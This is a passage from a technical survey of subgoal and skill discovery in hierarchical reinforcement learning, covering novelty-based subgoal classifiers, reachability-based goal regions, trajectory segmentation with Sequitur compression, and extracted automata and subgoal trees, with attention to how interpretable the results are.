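Visit counts fail on images, where a clock or a flickering pixel makes almost every state new. The September 2026 method of Bagaria and colleagues replaces them with a Coin Flip Network, a neural network whose output f(s) approximates 1/√N and gives similar values to similar images. The agent picks one of its existing options, follows it to its subgoal, and explores from there with a policy that seeks novelty. The algorithm then examines the trajectory from that exploration:

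1. Find the most novel state, s_N. Continue only if f(s_N) is more than one standard deviation above the running average of f.
2. Choose M dull states from the same trajectory for comparison. These baselines are the least novel states near s_N, and each must be at least one standard deviation less novel than s_N.
3. Measure the spike, Δ = f(s_N) − (1/M) Σ f(s_B), where the sum runs over the baselines.
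4. Divide the image s_N into candidate features, such as a key or a door.
5. Work out which features account for the spike.
6. Build a classifier that checks those features and ignores the rest of the image. It becomes the subgoal of a new option.

Novelty is near 1 for a state that is new to the agent and near 0.1 for a state it has visited 100 times. Step 5 divides the difference, a spike of about 0.9, among the features.

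In the two simpler test environments, step 5 uses counterfactual substitution. The algorithm uses the least novel state of the episode as a single baseline and replaces one feature of s_N with its value in that state. For example, if the agent has just picked up a key for the first time, putting the key back on the floor should make the image look familiar again, while moving a ball back to its old place should change little. A feature is considered relevant if resetting it lowers the novelty by more than 0.1.

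Resetting features one at a time gives misleading results when several features carry the same information. When the agent enters a new room, the walls, the ladders and the floor are all new at once. Resetting any one of them may barely reduce the novelty, because the others still show that the room is new. The Shapley value, a measure from game theory, accounts for this overlap by adding features in every possible order and averaging what each contributes. If either of two features is enough to produce a spike of 0.8, resetting them one at a time credits both with 0, while the Shapley value credits each with 0.4. Calculating it exactly takes too long for images, so Bagaria and colleagues use DeepSHAP, which estimates each pixel's contribution by working backwards through the network. They average these contributions over the pixels of each feature and keep the features that score more than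 one standard deviation above the mean. They use this version for Montezuma's Revenge, with 15 baselines from a window of 50 steps.

The classifier in step 6 is

g(s) = 1 if D(h(s_N), h(s)) < ξ, and 0 otherwise.

The function h extracts the relevant features, D measures how much they differ between the two states, and ξ is a threshold. The algorithm has only one positive example, s_N, so it cannot learn from data which differences to tolerate. It tolerates any difference outside the selected features. In Montezuma's Revenge, ξ is 0.7 and D is 1 minus the overlap of the bounding boxes (the area they share divided by the area they cover together), so an overlap of just over 30 per cent is enough.

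### Results and ablations

Bagaria and colleagues tested the method on three tasks with image observations and rare rewards: MiniGrid KeyCorridor, where the agent has to find a key and unlock a door; VisualTaxi, a 10×10 version of the taxi task with eight possible destinations; and Montezuma's Revenge. They compared the method with two agents without a hierarchy, one that explores at random (R2D2) and one that seeks novelty (CFN). They also compared it with Pixel Equality, which discovers subgoals in the same way but requires nearly every pixel to match.

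The new method had the best final score on all three tasks, over five runs per task. CFN did better than R2D2, as expected when random moves seldom reach a reward. Pixel Equality beat CFN in KeyCorridor but did worse than CFN in the other two tasks, so a hierarchy of badly defined subgoals can be worse than no hierarchy.

That comparison mixes two effects. The agent explores for new subgoals only after reaching an old one, so an agent with hard-to-reach subgoals also discovers fewer. To separate the effects, Bagaria and colleagues gave both hierarchical agents the same fixed set of novel states in Montezuma's Revenge and turned off discovery. Averaged over four runs, Pixel Equality still scored 0, while the feature-based classifiers scored about 1,100. Because the agents differed only in their choice of features, this is the strongest evidence in the paper that the choice matters.

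Other ablations set each of the two thresholds to one, two or three standard deviations, and most combinations scored above 1,000 over three runs. Lower thresholds for keeping a feature did better, which Bagaria and colleagues attribute to classifiers that generalise more broadly. This is surprising, because a lower threshold keeps more features and should make the test stricter. Perhaps larger boxes overlap more easily. They also replaced the Coin Flip Network with another novelty estimator, Random Network Distillation, in a run limited to discovering subgoals. Both estimators selected largely the same features, but Random Network Distillation spread its attribution more widely.

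In Montezuma's Revenge, the number of options grew quickly at first and levelled off at around 200. That number is manageable for the agent, but the list is long for a person to read, and the method does not show the order in which a successful run needs the options. Some options would also mislead a reader. One classifier fires when the player picks up a key with exactly one life left, and others follow moving enemies, which the agent cannot control.

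### Why a few features are easier to read

In a scene with ten features that can each take three values, a subgoal that specifies the whole state matches only one of 59,049 combinations, and it doesn't show which of the ten conditions matter. A subgoal that fixes two features matches 6,561 combinations and makes it clear that the other eight can vary. A person can check this by changing one of the eight and seeing whether the classifier still counts the subgoal as met.

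In KeyCorridor, one subgoal classifier fires when the agent is at a certain place and the yellow door is open. Another requires the agent to be in the middle-left room while the key is in the hallway, and a third fires whenever the agent enters the locked room with the ball, wherever the key is. Each subgoal can be described in a short sentence, but a person has to write it. The algorithm supplies only an image with boxes on it, and a box around the player could mean "on the ladder" or "in the upper half of the screen".

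The right number of features may also differ between uses of the same subgoal. *Hierarchical Goal Abstractions via Learned Subset Relations* proposes learning a partial order of goals from concrete to abstract, so an agent can choose how specific a goal should be.

### Regions from which the agent does the same thing

Subgoals can also be symbolic from the outset. Zadem, Mover and Nguyen (2023), in *Goal Space Abstraction in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Reachability Analysis*, introduced an algorithm called GARA that divides the state space into regions with no gaps or overlaps. Each region is a possible subgoal. Let R_k(G,G′) be the set of states the agent reaches if it starts anywhere in region G and heads for region G′ for k steps. GARA aims for a division in which every pair of regions satisfies

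R_k(G,G′) ⊆ G′ or R_k(G,G′) ∩ G′ = ∅.

In words, the agent reaches G′ from every state in G or from none. In the paper's example, an agent that goes right enters the target if it starts in the upper part of a region, but ends up elsewhere if it starts in the lower part. GARA therefore splits the region into these two parts.

Because an agent can't try every state in a continuous region, GARA trains a neural network to predict where the agent will be after k steps. A verification tool then computes a bound on the network's predictions for the whole region at once. *Goal Space Abstraction in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Set-Based Reachability Analysis*, a longer paper by Zadem, Mover and Nguyen, gives the splitting rule, which uses the share of the predicted volume that lies inside the target. The region counts as reaching the target if this share is above an upper threshold, and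 as missing it if the share is below a lower threshold. If the share is in between, the algorithm halves the region along one dimension and tests each half again.

GARA was tested in a U-shaped maze where the state consists of the agent's position and velocity in two dimensions. It began with the whole maze as one region and first separated the left half, where the agent had spent most of its time. It then found a smaller region in the top-left corner in which the agent is moving right, a good starting point for entering the right half. Later splits divided the right half around the exit. Over 20 runs, the agent's success rate came close to that of an agent with hand-drawn regions, while HIRO, a method that uses raw states as subgoals, did not solve the maze in the same training time.

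Each region is a list of ranges, so a reader can translate it directly into a description such as "top-left corner, moving right". The ranges describe the agent as well as the maze, because a region depends on what the current policy can do. An agent that could brake and turn more sharply might not need the condition on velocity. This dependence on the policy is useful to someone who wants to understand this particular agent, but it also means that the map of regions can change during training. GARA splits regions only after its predictions have stabilised.

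GARA assumes a deterministic environment and a state space of a few continuous variables, which it cuts into boxes parallel to the axes. The variables must be meaningful for the boxes to be interpretable, and a range of brightness for one pixel would not be. *Reconciling Spatial and Temporal Abstractions for Goal Representation* (Zadem, Mover and Nguyen, 2024) relaxes the limit on the number of variables with a new algorithm, STAR. Early in training the regions are large and far apart, and an agent told to reach one may never get there. STAR therefore adds a level between the one that selects a region and the one that moves the agent. This middle level selects a specific, nearer state on the way to the region. STAR worked on more complex control tasks, but its subgoals are somewhat harder to interpret because the middle level's targets are raw states. STAR also receives a reward at every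 step based on the distance to the goal, whereas GARA received one only at the exit, so the two results are not directly comparable.

STAR still uses boxes, and its guarantees still assume a deterministic environment. Under that assumption, the gap between the learned policy and the best one is bounded. *The intrinsic motivation of reinforcement and imitation learning for sequential tasks* (2024), which covers this line of work, adds that the splitting produces a division with the reachability property after a finite number of steps.

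### Rules that create new predicates

Demin and Ponomaryov (2022), in *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning with Multilevel Subgoal Discovery*, use an agent whose sensors already have names. Their test environment is a 25×25 grid with items of types 1 to k, where the agent can pick up an item of type 2 only after one of type 1, type 3 only after type 2, and so on. The agent senses what lies in the nearby squares and whether it has just picked something up, but not what it picked up earlier. It has no predefined reward, but it receives a description of its final goal in terms of its sensors, so it can detect when it has succeeded.

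From its history the agent learns rules such as

Right(type3), turn-right → Front(type3),

which means that if a type-3 item is on the right and the agent turns right, the item will be in front. Each rule has a probability, the share of past cases in which it held. The algorithm keeps a rule only if every shorter version has a lower probability, which removes conditions that contribute nothing. A policy is a chain of rules that ends at a goal.

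The algorithm finds subgoals by examining policies that succeed only some of the time. Suppose the agent has stepped onto a type-3 item 100 times and picked it up only the 30 times when it had already collected a type-2 item. The policy's success rate is 0.3. The algorithm takes a candidate description from the states the agent has visited, here "on a type-2 item, just picked something up", and creates a new predicate that is true if the agent has achieved this state before. Demin and Ponomaryov call this predicate HasType2. With HasType2 as an extra condition, the policy succeeds in 30 of 30 cases, a rate of 1. The gain of 0.7 exceeds the threshold of 0.2, so the algorithm keeps the predicate and makes the state a subgoal.

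HasType2 can now appear in rules like any other sensor. It is also a goal with its own policies, and applying the same test to those policies yields HasType1. This process can repeat any number of times, so the hierarchy can be as deep as the task requires. Each new predicate is defined in terms of older ones, so a reader can trace its definition back to the original sensors. The definitions are readable because those sensors have meaningful names. If the sensors were called x₁ to x₁₀, the definitions would be just as exact but much harder to understand.

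The experiments are small, and Demin and Ponomaryov call them preliminary. With one type of item, the agent correctly found no subgoals. With three types, an agent limited to one new predicate did much worse than an agent without that limit, which performed well after its first 2,000 random actions. Performance fluctuated a lot because the agent senses only nearby squares and has to wander when they are empty.

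The method needs discrete sensors. It also assumes that no subgoal rules out another and that the agent never loses a subgoal once it has achieved it, so it would have trouble with a battery that runs down. The classifiers of Bagaria and colleagues relax the need for discrete sensors, since the agent derives them from pixels. However, they do not build on one another as HasType2 builds on HasType1, so the older method still has that advantage.

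### Common, novel and required

The doorway between the two rooms has high betweenness because many shortest paths pass through it, and this score doesn't depend on the task. If the goal is in the room where the agent starts, the doorway still scores 625, even though the agent doesn't need to go through it. If the wall has two doorways in symmetrical positions, each still scores about 312, but neither is required because the agent can use the other.

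Novelty depends on the agent's history. On the first visit, a dead end is as novel as the room with the key, and both become less novel with repeated visits, even though the key is still necessary. A spike in novelty is therefore a good reason to explore from a state, but weak evidence that the agent must reach that state to complete the task.

A state is required if no successful trajectory can avoid it. The diamond robot's charger is required, but it is hard to find with any of the structural signals when the state includes only the robot's position. The charger is at the edge of the map, where few shortest paths pass, and on a first visit it is no more novel than any other square. Success labels can reveal it, and so can adding the battery level to the state. By contrast, every square of an unavoidable corridor is both common and required, so it is hard to tell which one a name refers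 to.

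## Cutting trajectories into segments and compressing them

Segmentation methods cut each trajectory into segments, each treated as one skill, and look for segments that recur. They treat the whole walk down an unavoidable corridor as one unit, so they don't have to pick one of its squares as a subgoal. They don't need a record of success or failure. Some also build a hierarchy by compressing the resulting sequence of skills, combining skills that often occur together into larger ones.

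### Many ways to cut the same trajectory

*CompILE* (Kipf, Li et al., 2018) divides demonstrations containing both states and actions into segments. One network predicts where the first segment ends and summarises that segment as a code, z. It then masks the segment and repeats this on the rest. A second network, π(a|s,z), predicts actions from the states and codes, and training brings its predictions closer to the demonstrated actions.

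*Learning Options via Compression* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) points out that a method can reproduce the data perfectly with one skill for each entire trajectory, or with a new skill at every step, so a good match does not determine where to cut. Neither extreme helps with a new task, and neither would help a reader understand the agent's behaviour. CompILE discourages both with a Poisson prior that favours segment lengths near λ. With λ = 5, the prior makes a segment of 5 steps about five times as likely as a segment of 1 step, and over 600,000 times as likely as one of 20. The user therefore has to know roughly how long a skill lasts, and must also set the maximum number of segments.

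Jiang and colleagues penalise long descriptions instead. Their penalty is

L = n · H(z),

where n is the average number of skills per trajectory and H(z) is the entropy of the skills, the average number of bits needed to say which one comes next. Suppose a trajectory has 33 steps and the agent uses 16 actions equally often. Treating each action as a skill costs 33 × 4 = 132 bits, while seven segments drawn equally from five skills cost 7 × 2.32, or about 16 bits. But giving each of 500 trajectories its own skill costs only 9 bits, because L counts the message and leaves out the skills needed to decode it. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they do not minimise this second part directly. In practice their method has a fixed number of codes, which rules out a separate skill for every trajectory in a large dataset.

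*Learning Task Decomposition with Ordered Memory Policy Network* (Lu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduces OMPN, a network that builds several levels of subtasks at once. It has a stack of memory slots, one for each level. While a low-level subtask continues, the network updates only the bottom of the stack. When the subtask ends, the network rewrites the stack from a higher slot, and this jump marks a boundary between subtasks.

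All three methods learn from actions. *Unsupervised Hierarchical Skill Discovery* (Harvey, Nangue Tasse and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, HiSD, that needs only observations, so in principle it could work on ordinary video. HiSD first gives every frame a skill number and then compresses the sequence of numbers.

### Labelling frames by optimal transport

HiSD first turns each frame into a list of numbers. For Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft, it uses principal component analysis, which reduces an image to 650 numbers that keep about 99 per cent of the variation. For Minecraft, it uses 512 features from MineCLIP, a network trained on videos of the game.

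It then applies a segmentation method called ASOT, which Xu and Gould (2024) developed in *Temporally Consistent Unbalanced Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Action Segmentation* for videos of activities such as making breakfast. Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving a quantity from one set of places to another at the lowest cost. Here the quantity is the frames and the destinations are K skills. The result is a table Γ with a row for each frame and a column for each skill, and HiSD chooses the table that minimises

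⟨C,Γ⟩ + η R(Γ) + λ D(Γᵀ1 ‖ q).

Each part prevents a different fault:

- ⟨C,Γ⟩ is the matching cost. C is 1 minus the cosine similarity between a frame's vector and a skill's vector, so this term keeps frames away from skills they do not resemble.
- R(Γ) adds a cost whenever frames close together in time go to different skills. It stops the labels from flickering.
- D(Γᵀ1 ‖ q) is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the skills' shares of the frames are from equal shares q. It discourages one skill from absorbing nearly everything.
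- A constraint fixes the total of every row, so that no frame goes unassigned.

Suppose one frame in the middle of a wood-cutting stretch looks slightly more like stone, with a matching cost of 0.3 for stone and 0.4 for wood. Based on matching cost alone, the frame would be labelled "stone". But if each pair of neighbouring frames with different labels adds a penalty of more than 0.05, the two penalties outweigh the 0.1 saving and the frame is labelled "wood".

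When Xu and Gould remove the temporal term from the objective, the segmentation breaks into fragments. Forcing equal shares, instead of only encouraging them, produces smooth segments in the wrong places. Equal shares would suit these games badly because gathering wood takes far more frames than crafting a tool.

ASOT learns the skill vectors. It initializes them with a standard clustering algorithm, solves for Γ, and uses the result as labels to train both the vectors and the network that encodes the frames. It then solves for Γ again with the improved vectors.

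The three terms above enforce no particular order of skills, as Harvey and colleagues say of this formulation, but ASOT's training has an optional extra penalty, ρ|i/N − j/K|, for assigning frame i of N to skill j of K. This penalty favours assigning early frames to low-numbered skills and late frames to high-numbered ones. In the HiSD experiments, the search range for ρ was 0.001 to 0.3, so training included at least a weak preference for a common order.

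Finally, HiSD labels each frame with the skill that has the largest entry in its row, then merges each run of identical labels into one symbol. Forty frames of wood followed by three of bench become "wood bench". This removes differences in duration, but it also hides repetition. An agent that gathers wood twice and then stone twice produces the same two symbols as one that gathers each once.

### Sequitur by hand

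To find larger units, HiSD uses Sequitur, a compression algorithm from 1997. It replaces repeated phrases with new symbols, and Nevill-Manning and Witten, in *Identifying Hierarchical Structure in Sequences*, define it by two constraints:

- No pair of adjacent symbols appears more than once in the grammar.
- Every rule is used more than once.

For example, HiSD joins the two episodes "wood bench pick stone" and "wood bench pick wood stone" into one string with a boundary token, φ. Here, "pick" means making a wooden pickaxe. In the table, w, b, p and s stand for the four skills, and S is the whole string.

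| Symbols read | Grammar | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| w b p s φ w | S → w b p s φ w | No pair repeats |
| b | S → A p s φ A; A → w b | "w b" appeared twice |
| p | S → B s φ B; B → A p; A → w b | "A p" appeared twice |
| – | S → B s φ B; B → w b p | Only B used A, so A was removed |
| w s | S → B s φ B w s; B → w b p | No pair repeats |

The episodes are now "B stone" and "B wood stone", where B stands for "wood bench pick". Drawn as a tree, each episode has a branch for making the pickaxe, followed by what the agent did next. This shortens the description from ten symbols to nine, and the saving grows as more episodes share B.

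The boundary φ must stay outside every rule. Suppose a third episode is "wood bench pick stone" again. If rules could contain φ, the pair "s φ" would repeat at the end of the second episode, and Sequitur would go on to build D → s φ B, which means "get stone, end the episode, then make a pickaxe in the next one". That pattern comes only from storing the episodes one after another. HiSD forbids φ in rules, so Sequitur finds E → B s instead, and the first and third episodes both become E.

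The third episode also changed the tree of the first, which now has an extra level. A tree from Sequitur therefore depends on the other episodes in the collection, and even on their order. For example, if Sequitur processes the episodes "stone wood", "stone wood coal" and "wood coal" in that order, it gives the middle episode the structure (stone wood) coal. In reverse order, it gives that episode the structure stone (wood coal). Nevill-Manning and Witten note that several grammars can satisfy both constraints, and they accept any of them. That is reasonable for compression, but someone who reads the brackets as the agent's plan would infer a different plan from each order.

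### Segmentation scores

Harvey and colleagues simplified Craftax by removing monsters and hunger and showing the whole map. A planner with hand-written heuristics produced 500 expert trajectories for each of four task settings, averaging 15 to 33 steps depending on the setting. They did not simplify Minecraft. There, they ran a pretrained OpenAI agent, which wanders and repeats itself, until it had collected two blocks of stone, and kept 500 episodes averaging 786 steps. They took the reference labels from the game's logs and changes in the inventory. One version of the Minecraft labels has 44 skills, including separate ones for oak and birch logs, and the other groups these 44 skills into 14.

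The main score is mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each skill, this divides the number of frames where the discovered and reference labels agree by the number of frames where either occurs. If the reference puts wood at frames 1–10 and a method puts it at frames 6–15, the score is 5/15, or 33 per cent. Discovered skills have only numbers, so they must first be matched to reference labels. This can be done separately for each episode, which lets "skill 3" mean wood in one episode and stone in the next, or once for the whole collection. Matching once is stricter and matters more for a reader, who needs a symbol to keep its meaning. The table gives the score under this stricter matching, averaged over five runs, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

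| Task | HiSD | CompILE | OMPN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Craftax, wood and stone in any order | 58% ± 16 | 74% ± 4 | 72% ± 11 |
| Craftax, stone pickaxe, fixed order | 65% ± 17 | 40% ± 18 | 26% ± 4 |
| Craftax, stone pickaxe, varied order | 56% ± 3 | 29% ± 3 | 21% ± 2 |
| Craftax, mixed goals | 53% ± 11 | 41% ± 8 | 34% ± 13 |
| Minecraft, 44 skills | 12% ± 1 | 2% ± 1 | 7% ± 3 |
| Minecraft, 14 skills | 33% ± 5 | 5% ± 2 | 8% ± 4 |

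HiSD had the highest average on every task except the simplest, which has only two skills. Its lead is clearest on the pickaxe task with varied order and on Minecraft; on the other tasks, its interval overlaps with CompILE's. All three methods received K, but the two baselines, CompILE and OMPN, also received the correct order of subtasks. In addition, CompILE received the number of segments, and OMPN received the depth of the hierarchy.

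In other respects the comparison favoured HiSD. In Minecraft, Harvey and colleagues tuned HiSD with an automated search but set the baselines by hand because searching their settings would have taken too much computation. They also had to convert the mouse and keyboard commands into 2,385 actions for the baselines, which makes learning from actions harder. On simple frame accuracy, matched episode by episode, OMPN beats HiSD on both versions of Minecraft, by 54 to 38 per cent and 54 to 51 per cent. But a method can do well on that measure by giving most frames the most common label, so mIoU is the better measure.

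Even so, an mIoU of 12 per cent with 44 skills is poor. The segments would often have the wrong skill or the wrong boundaries.

HiSD's dependence on K is harder to judge, because Harvey and colleagues ran each value only once. On the fixed-order pickaxe task, average mIoU was 0.78 with the correct K of 5, 0.47 with 6 and 0.76 with 7. On the two-skill task, it fell from 0.72 to 0.40 with one extra skill. They describe the method as fairly robust when K is too high, but that fits only the varied-order pickaxe task well, where 5, 6 and 7 skills all scored about 0.6.

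### What the tree metrics measure

To assess the hierarchies, Harvey and colleagues count the different trees each method produces from the 500 episodes and measure the trees' depth, number of nodes and branching. They compare these figures with those for trees that their modified Sequitur built from the reference labels. For each method they use the run with the best mIoU, which someone without reference labels could not identify.

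| Task | Different trees: reference / HiSD / OMPN | Average size: reference / HiSD / OMPN |
|---|---|---|
| Wood and stone | 9 / 9 / 499 | 6.0 / 4.7 / 6.7 |
| Pickaxe, fixed order | 1 / 36 / 500 | 9.0 / 13.4 / 16.2 |
| Pickaxe, varied order | 7 / 47 / 500 | 11.9 / 12.8 / 15.5 |
| Mixed goals | 5 / 13 / 391 | 5.7 / 8.1 / 7.5 |
| Minecraft, 44 skills | 293 / 500 / 500 | 22.7 / 283.3 / 113.2 |
| Minecraft, 14 skills | 151 / 500 / 500 | 21.4 / 83.9 / 113.2 |

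In Craftax, HiSD reuses its trees far more than OMPN, which produces a new one for almost every episode. In Minecraft, neither method reuses any. Harvey and colleagues attribute this to segmentation errors. Sequitur detects only exact repeats, so one wrong label within a phrase prevents a match.

Because Sequitur also built the reference trees, these figures measure how much the segmentation errors distort its output, not whether its trees are right. For example, every episode of the fixed-order pickaxe task has the same sequence of seven segments. With no variation to indicate where one subtask ends and another begins, Sequitur compresses the whole sequence into one rule, and the reference tree is a flat list of seven steps. HiSD's trees for this task are twice as deep and show subtasks in different orders. This variation most likely comes from segmentation errors, since the true order was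 fixed, but Harvey and colleagues interpret it as alternative orders of the subtasks and call the trees more informative for that reason.

### Using the hierarchy to learn a task

A separate experiment tested whether the hierarchies help an agent learn. Harvey and colleagues turned each discovered skill into an option. They trained classifiers to recognise where the skill can start and stop, and a policy to imitate the actions in its segments, so this stage does need actions. They also turned every internal node of a tree into a longer option that runs its children in order.

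On a Craftax task with a single reward for making a wooden pickaxe, the agent with HiSD's hierarchy came close to the best possible score within about 30,000 steps. It learned faster than an agent with the same skills but no hierarchy, and an agent with only elementary actions failed. In Minecraft, the agent with the hierarchy collected a log about half the time, compared with 100 per cent for skills from the reference labels.

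The hierarchy's main benefit was speed. In a follow-up on the pickaxe task with 100,000 training steps, agents with and without the hierarchy both finished at 0.97 when they had actions for all 500 episodes. With actions for only 100 episodes, the flat skills scored 0.82 and the hierarchy scored 0.30, since errors in the individual skills add up when an option chains them together. Results varied widely between runs. With 50 episodes, every version scored zero, including those built on reference labels.

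The stopping classifiers matter because an option's stopping condition is its subgoal. In Craftax, the classifiers for HiSD's skills had an F1 score (which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms) of 0.88 for starts but only 0.53 for stops. In Minecraft, the score for stops was 0.11, so Harvey and colleagues gave up on these classifiers there. Classifiers for the reference skills did about as badly on stops, at 0.57 in Craftax and 0.09 in Minecraft, so faulty segments are not the main cause. Evidently, knowing when a stretch of behaviour ended isn't enough to identify the condition that ended it.

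### Clusters and an automaton

A tree also has trouble with routes that split and rejoin, and with retries. Pan, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Neural Automaton Policies*, extract an automaton instead, from recordings of robot arms. Some methods learn automata from traces that already carry symbols, but theirs, called ENAP, first has to create the symbols:

1. Turn each observation, a camera image plus the robot's own pose, into a vector. Group the vectors with HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that chooses the number of clusters itself. Each cluster is a symbol.
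2. Train a recurrent network to summarise the history of actions and symbols as a vector, h. It learns to predict the next action and symbol, and an extra loss pulls consecutive vectors together while the symbol stays the same and pushes them apart when it changes.
3. Treat histories as the same node if the cosine similarity of their vectors exceeds a threshold. If a recorded step leads to a vector that matches no node, add a new one.
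4. Check whether some path through the automaton explains each test trajectory. If none does, add the part that failed to the set of nodes and repeat.
5. Merge nodes that only reflect time passing within one phase.

Steps 3 and 4 adapt L*, an algorithm that learns an automaton by querying an oracle for the outcome of any sequence of inputs. ENAP has no oracle, so it searches the recordings for similar histories instead. Each edge of the finished automaton stores the average action taken there, and another network corrects that action for the current image. Training alternates between this network and the automaton, so the symbols change as the encoder improves.

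Pan and colleagues demonstrate the extraction on a 4×4 grid with two routes to the goal:

- 0, 4, 8, 9, 13, 14, 15
- 0, 4, 8, 9, 10, 14, 15

The automaton branches after square 9 and rejoins at square 14. Sequitur would write these routes as "B 13 C" and "B 10 C", with B = 0 4 8 9 and C = 14 15. It finds the same shared parts, but the grammar does not record that 13 and 10 are alternatives. Automata can also contain loops. In a Lego-stacking task, ENAP's automaton has a loop at the alignment step, which the robot often uses to try again.

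ENAP controlled a real robot arm on three tasks, with about 25 demonstrations for each, and succeeded 88, 94 and 94 per cent of the time. π0.5, a general-purpose robot model with about 150 times as many parameters, succeeded 59, 76 and 65 per cent of the time. These percentages are consistent with 17 attempts per task, which would make the differences three to five attempts. In simulation, ENAP's gains over the best baseline were smaller, such as 76.0 against 73.6 per cent for stacking two cubes. ENAP can also extract an automaton from an existing robot model. On a five-stage sequence, this raised the success rate of one such model, FLOWER, from 90.6 to 96.8 per cent.

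A robot's success with an automaton does not show that the automaton matches the task as a person would describe it. Different encoders produced different automata for the same peg-insertion task, and Pan and colleagues judge an abstraction by how well the robot performs with it. When they gave the Lego task six starting positions, ENAP found three branches and grouped positions that lay along the camera's line of sight. This grouping may be efficient for this robot, but another camera angle could produce different groups. The published diagrams are also tidier than the automata used for control, because Pan and colleagues reclustered the data to remove noise before drawing them.

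### What a short description guarantees

Sequitur guarantees that its grammar expands back into exactly the string it read, and that every rule stands for a substring that occurred at least twice. Nevill-Manning and Witten point out that the result is not strictly a grammar, because it generates only that one string. It doesn't show which other sequences would complete the task.

Compression does not show that a rule is a goal of the agent. When Nevill-Manning and Witten ran Sequitur on the English Bible, it split "beginning" into "begin" and "ning", which saves space even though "ning" has no meaning of its own. Similarly, a robot that always turns left after leaving its dock would produce a rule that compresses just as well, even if the turn is only a habit. A vital step that happens only once in the whole collection never becomes part of a rule. HiSD cannot separate habits from requirements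 by comparing successes with failures, because its demonstrations contain only successes.

The symbols are also just numbers, so their names have to come from another source. HiSD's output for the first pickaxe episode might be "4 1 3 2", which the researchers could translate to "wood bench pick stone" only because they had reference labels to match it with. For ENAP, a GPT model looked at typical images from each cluster and supplied names such as "Hold", but the robot's behaviour doesn't depend on these names.

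## Arranging subgoals into trees and automata

Unlike Sequitur, the methods in this section use the outcome of each episode. They look for a structure consistent with both that outcome and the order of events. LSTOC arranges unnamed key states into a tree. Other methods start with a symbol for each event and learn an automaton that gives the order. In a more recent approach, the agent itself tests which subgoals make others possible.

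### How LSTOC grows its tree

Xu and Fekri's LSTOC builds the subgoal tree depth first, following one route to the end of the task before it looks for another. It searches for each new subgoal from one node, the working node. It applies its contrastive step to the episodes that visit, in order, the key states on the path from the root to the working node. LSTOC adds the key state it finds as a child of the working node, and this child becomes the new working node.

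The descent ends when the agent succeeds every time it follows the path. LSTOC records that path as a satisfying sequence, and any successful trajectory that contains it counts as explained. The algorithm then returns to the parent node and checks for unexplained successes that follow the parent's path. If it finds any, the parent must have another branch.

Suppose the diamond robot has 200 successes, 115 with the wheel and 85 with the board:

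| Working node | Unexplained successes that follow its path | What LSTOC does |
|---|---|---|
| Root | 200 | Finds the charger, (0,9) |
| Charger | 200 | Finds the wheel, (7,1) |
| Wheel | 115 | Finds the diamond, (9,9) |
| Diamond, after the wheel | 115 | Records the path and returns to the wheel |
| Wheel | 0 | Returns to the charger |
| Charger | 85 | Finds the board, (3,7) |
| Board | 85 | Finds the diamond again |
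| Diamond, after the board | 85 | Records the path and returns to the board |
| Board, then charger, then root | 0 | Stops |

The second time, LSTOC matches (9,9) to a key state it has already found, so the finished tree has five nodes below the root but only four distinct subgoals.

LSTOC searches a branch only when it has at least 80 unexplained successes. With 50 board successes instead of 85, the robot would have to collect more. The algorithm stops only when its paths explain every success, so even a few unexplained successes keep it running. If the environment mistakenly reported one failure as a success, and no path explained it, the robot would have to keep exploring until it had 80 such episodes.

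### Steering the robot towards the working node

While the tree grows, LSTOC keeps training the policy that collects the episodes. The robot receives a small extra reward for each key state on the working path if it reaches them in order. When the board is the working node, the robot receives one reward at the charger and another at the board, but neither if it fetches the board first.

This steering is why LSTOC needed 33 to 54 per cent fewer episodes than fixed exploration. That comparison doesn't measure the benefit of building a tree, since every version tested builds one. The extra rewards also help less with finding alternatives, because nothing directs the robot to the board once LSTOC has returned to the charger.

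### The specification's part in discovery

The user's task specification affects the tree in two ways. If a path grows longer than any in the specification, LSTOC starts again with a threshold of 160 successes, then 240, and so on. At the end, LSTOC must also be able to match the key states to the symbols in the specification.

The length test detects unnecessary subgoals but not missing ones. Suppose the contrastive step returned the diamond at (9,9) first, which could happen with longer training. Every success ends there, so a path containing only (9,9) would explain them all. The tree would be complete after one node, well within the permitted length. Only the matching step would reveal the mistake, because it cannot assign four symbols to one key state.

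The test can also reject a tree with no mistakes. In an example from Xu and Fekri, the agent picks up a red ball, walks through a corridor to another room, and picks up a blue ball and then a green one. LSTOC finds four key states, including one in the corridor, while the specification has three symbols. Xu and Fekri discuss this as a problem for naming, but the path is also too long under their restart rule. Raising the threshold would not remove the corridor state, because every successful trajectory passes through it, so the algorithm would restart forever if followed literally.

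Because the tree excludes loops, it also cannot represent "try again until the door opens", which an automaton represents with an arrow back to an earlier stage.

### Learning an automaton from labelled traces

Several methods learn an automaton when the agent already has a labelling function but doesn't know how the events combine into a task. Their input is a set of traces, the lists of symbols that episodes produce. The agent also knows how each trace ended. It is a goal trace if the agent completed the task, a dead-end trace if the episode ended in a failure that the agent could not undo, and an incomplete trace if neither has happened yet. The automaton has an accepting stage for success and a rejecting stage for irreversible failure. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues look for one that meets these constraints:

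- Every goal trace ends in the accepting stage.
- Every dead-end trace ends in the rejecting stage.
- Every incomplete trace ends in some other stage.
- At most one arrow out of a stage applies to any set of simultaneous events, so the machine is deterministic.
- No machine with fewer stages satisfies the other constraints.

Suppose an agent must take coffee to an office without stepping on a decoration, and has produced four traces. "Coffee, office" is a goal trace, "coffee" and "office" are incomplete, and "decoration" is a dead end. The search begins with a starting stage, an accepting stage and a rejecting stage. An arrow from start to acceptance on "office" would accept the goal trace, but also the incomplete trace "office". An arrow on "coffee" has the same problem. Three stages are not enough, so the search adds a fourth, u₁. Now "coffee" can lead from the start to u₁ and "office"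 from u₁ to acceptance, while "decoration" leads from the start to rejection.

Later the agent picks up coffee and then steps on a decoration. This trace is a dead end, but the machine is still in u₁ when it finishes. The counterexample triggers a new search, which adds an arrow from u₁ to rejection. If the agent then finds a square with both coffee and a decoration, two arrows out of the starting stage apply at once. To keep the machine deterministic, one arrow's condition must become "coffee and no decoration".

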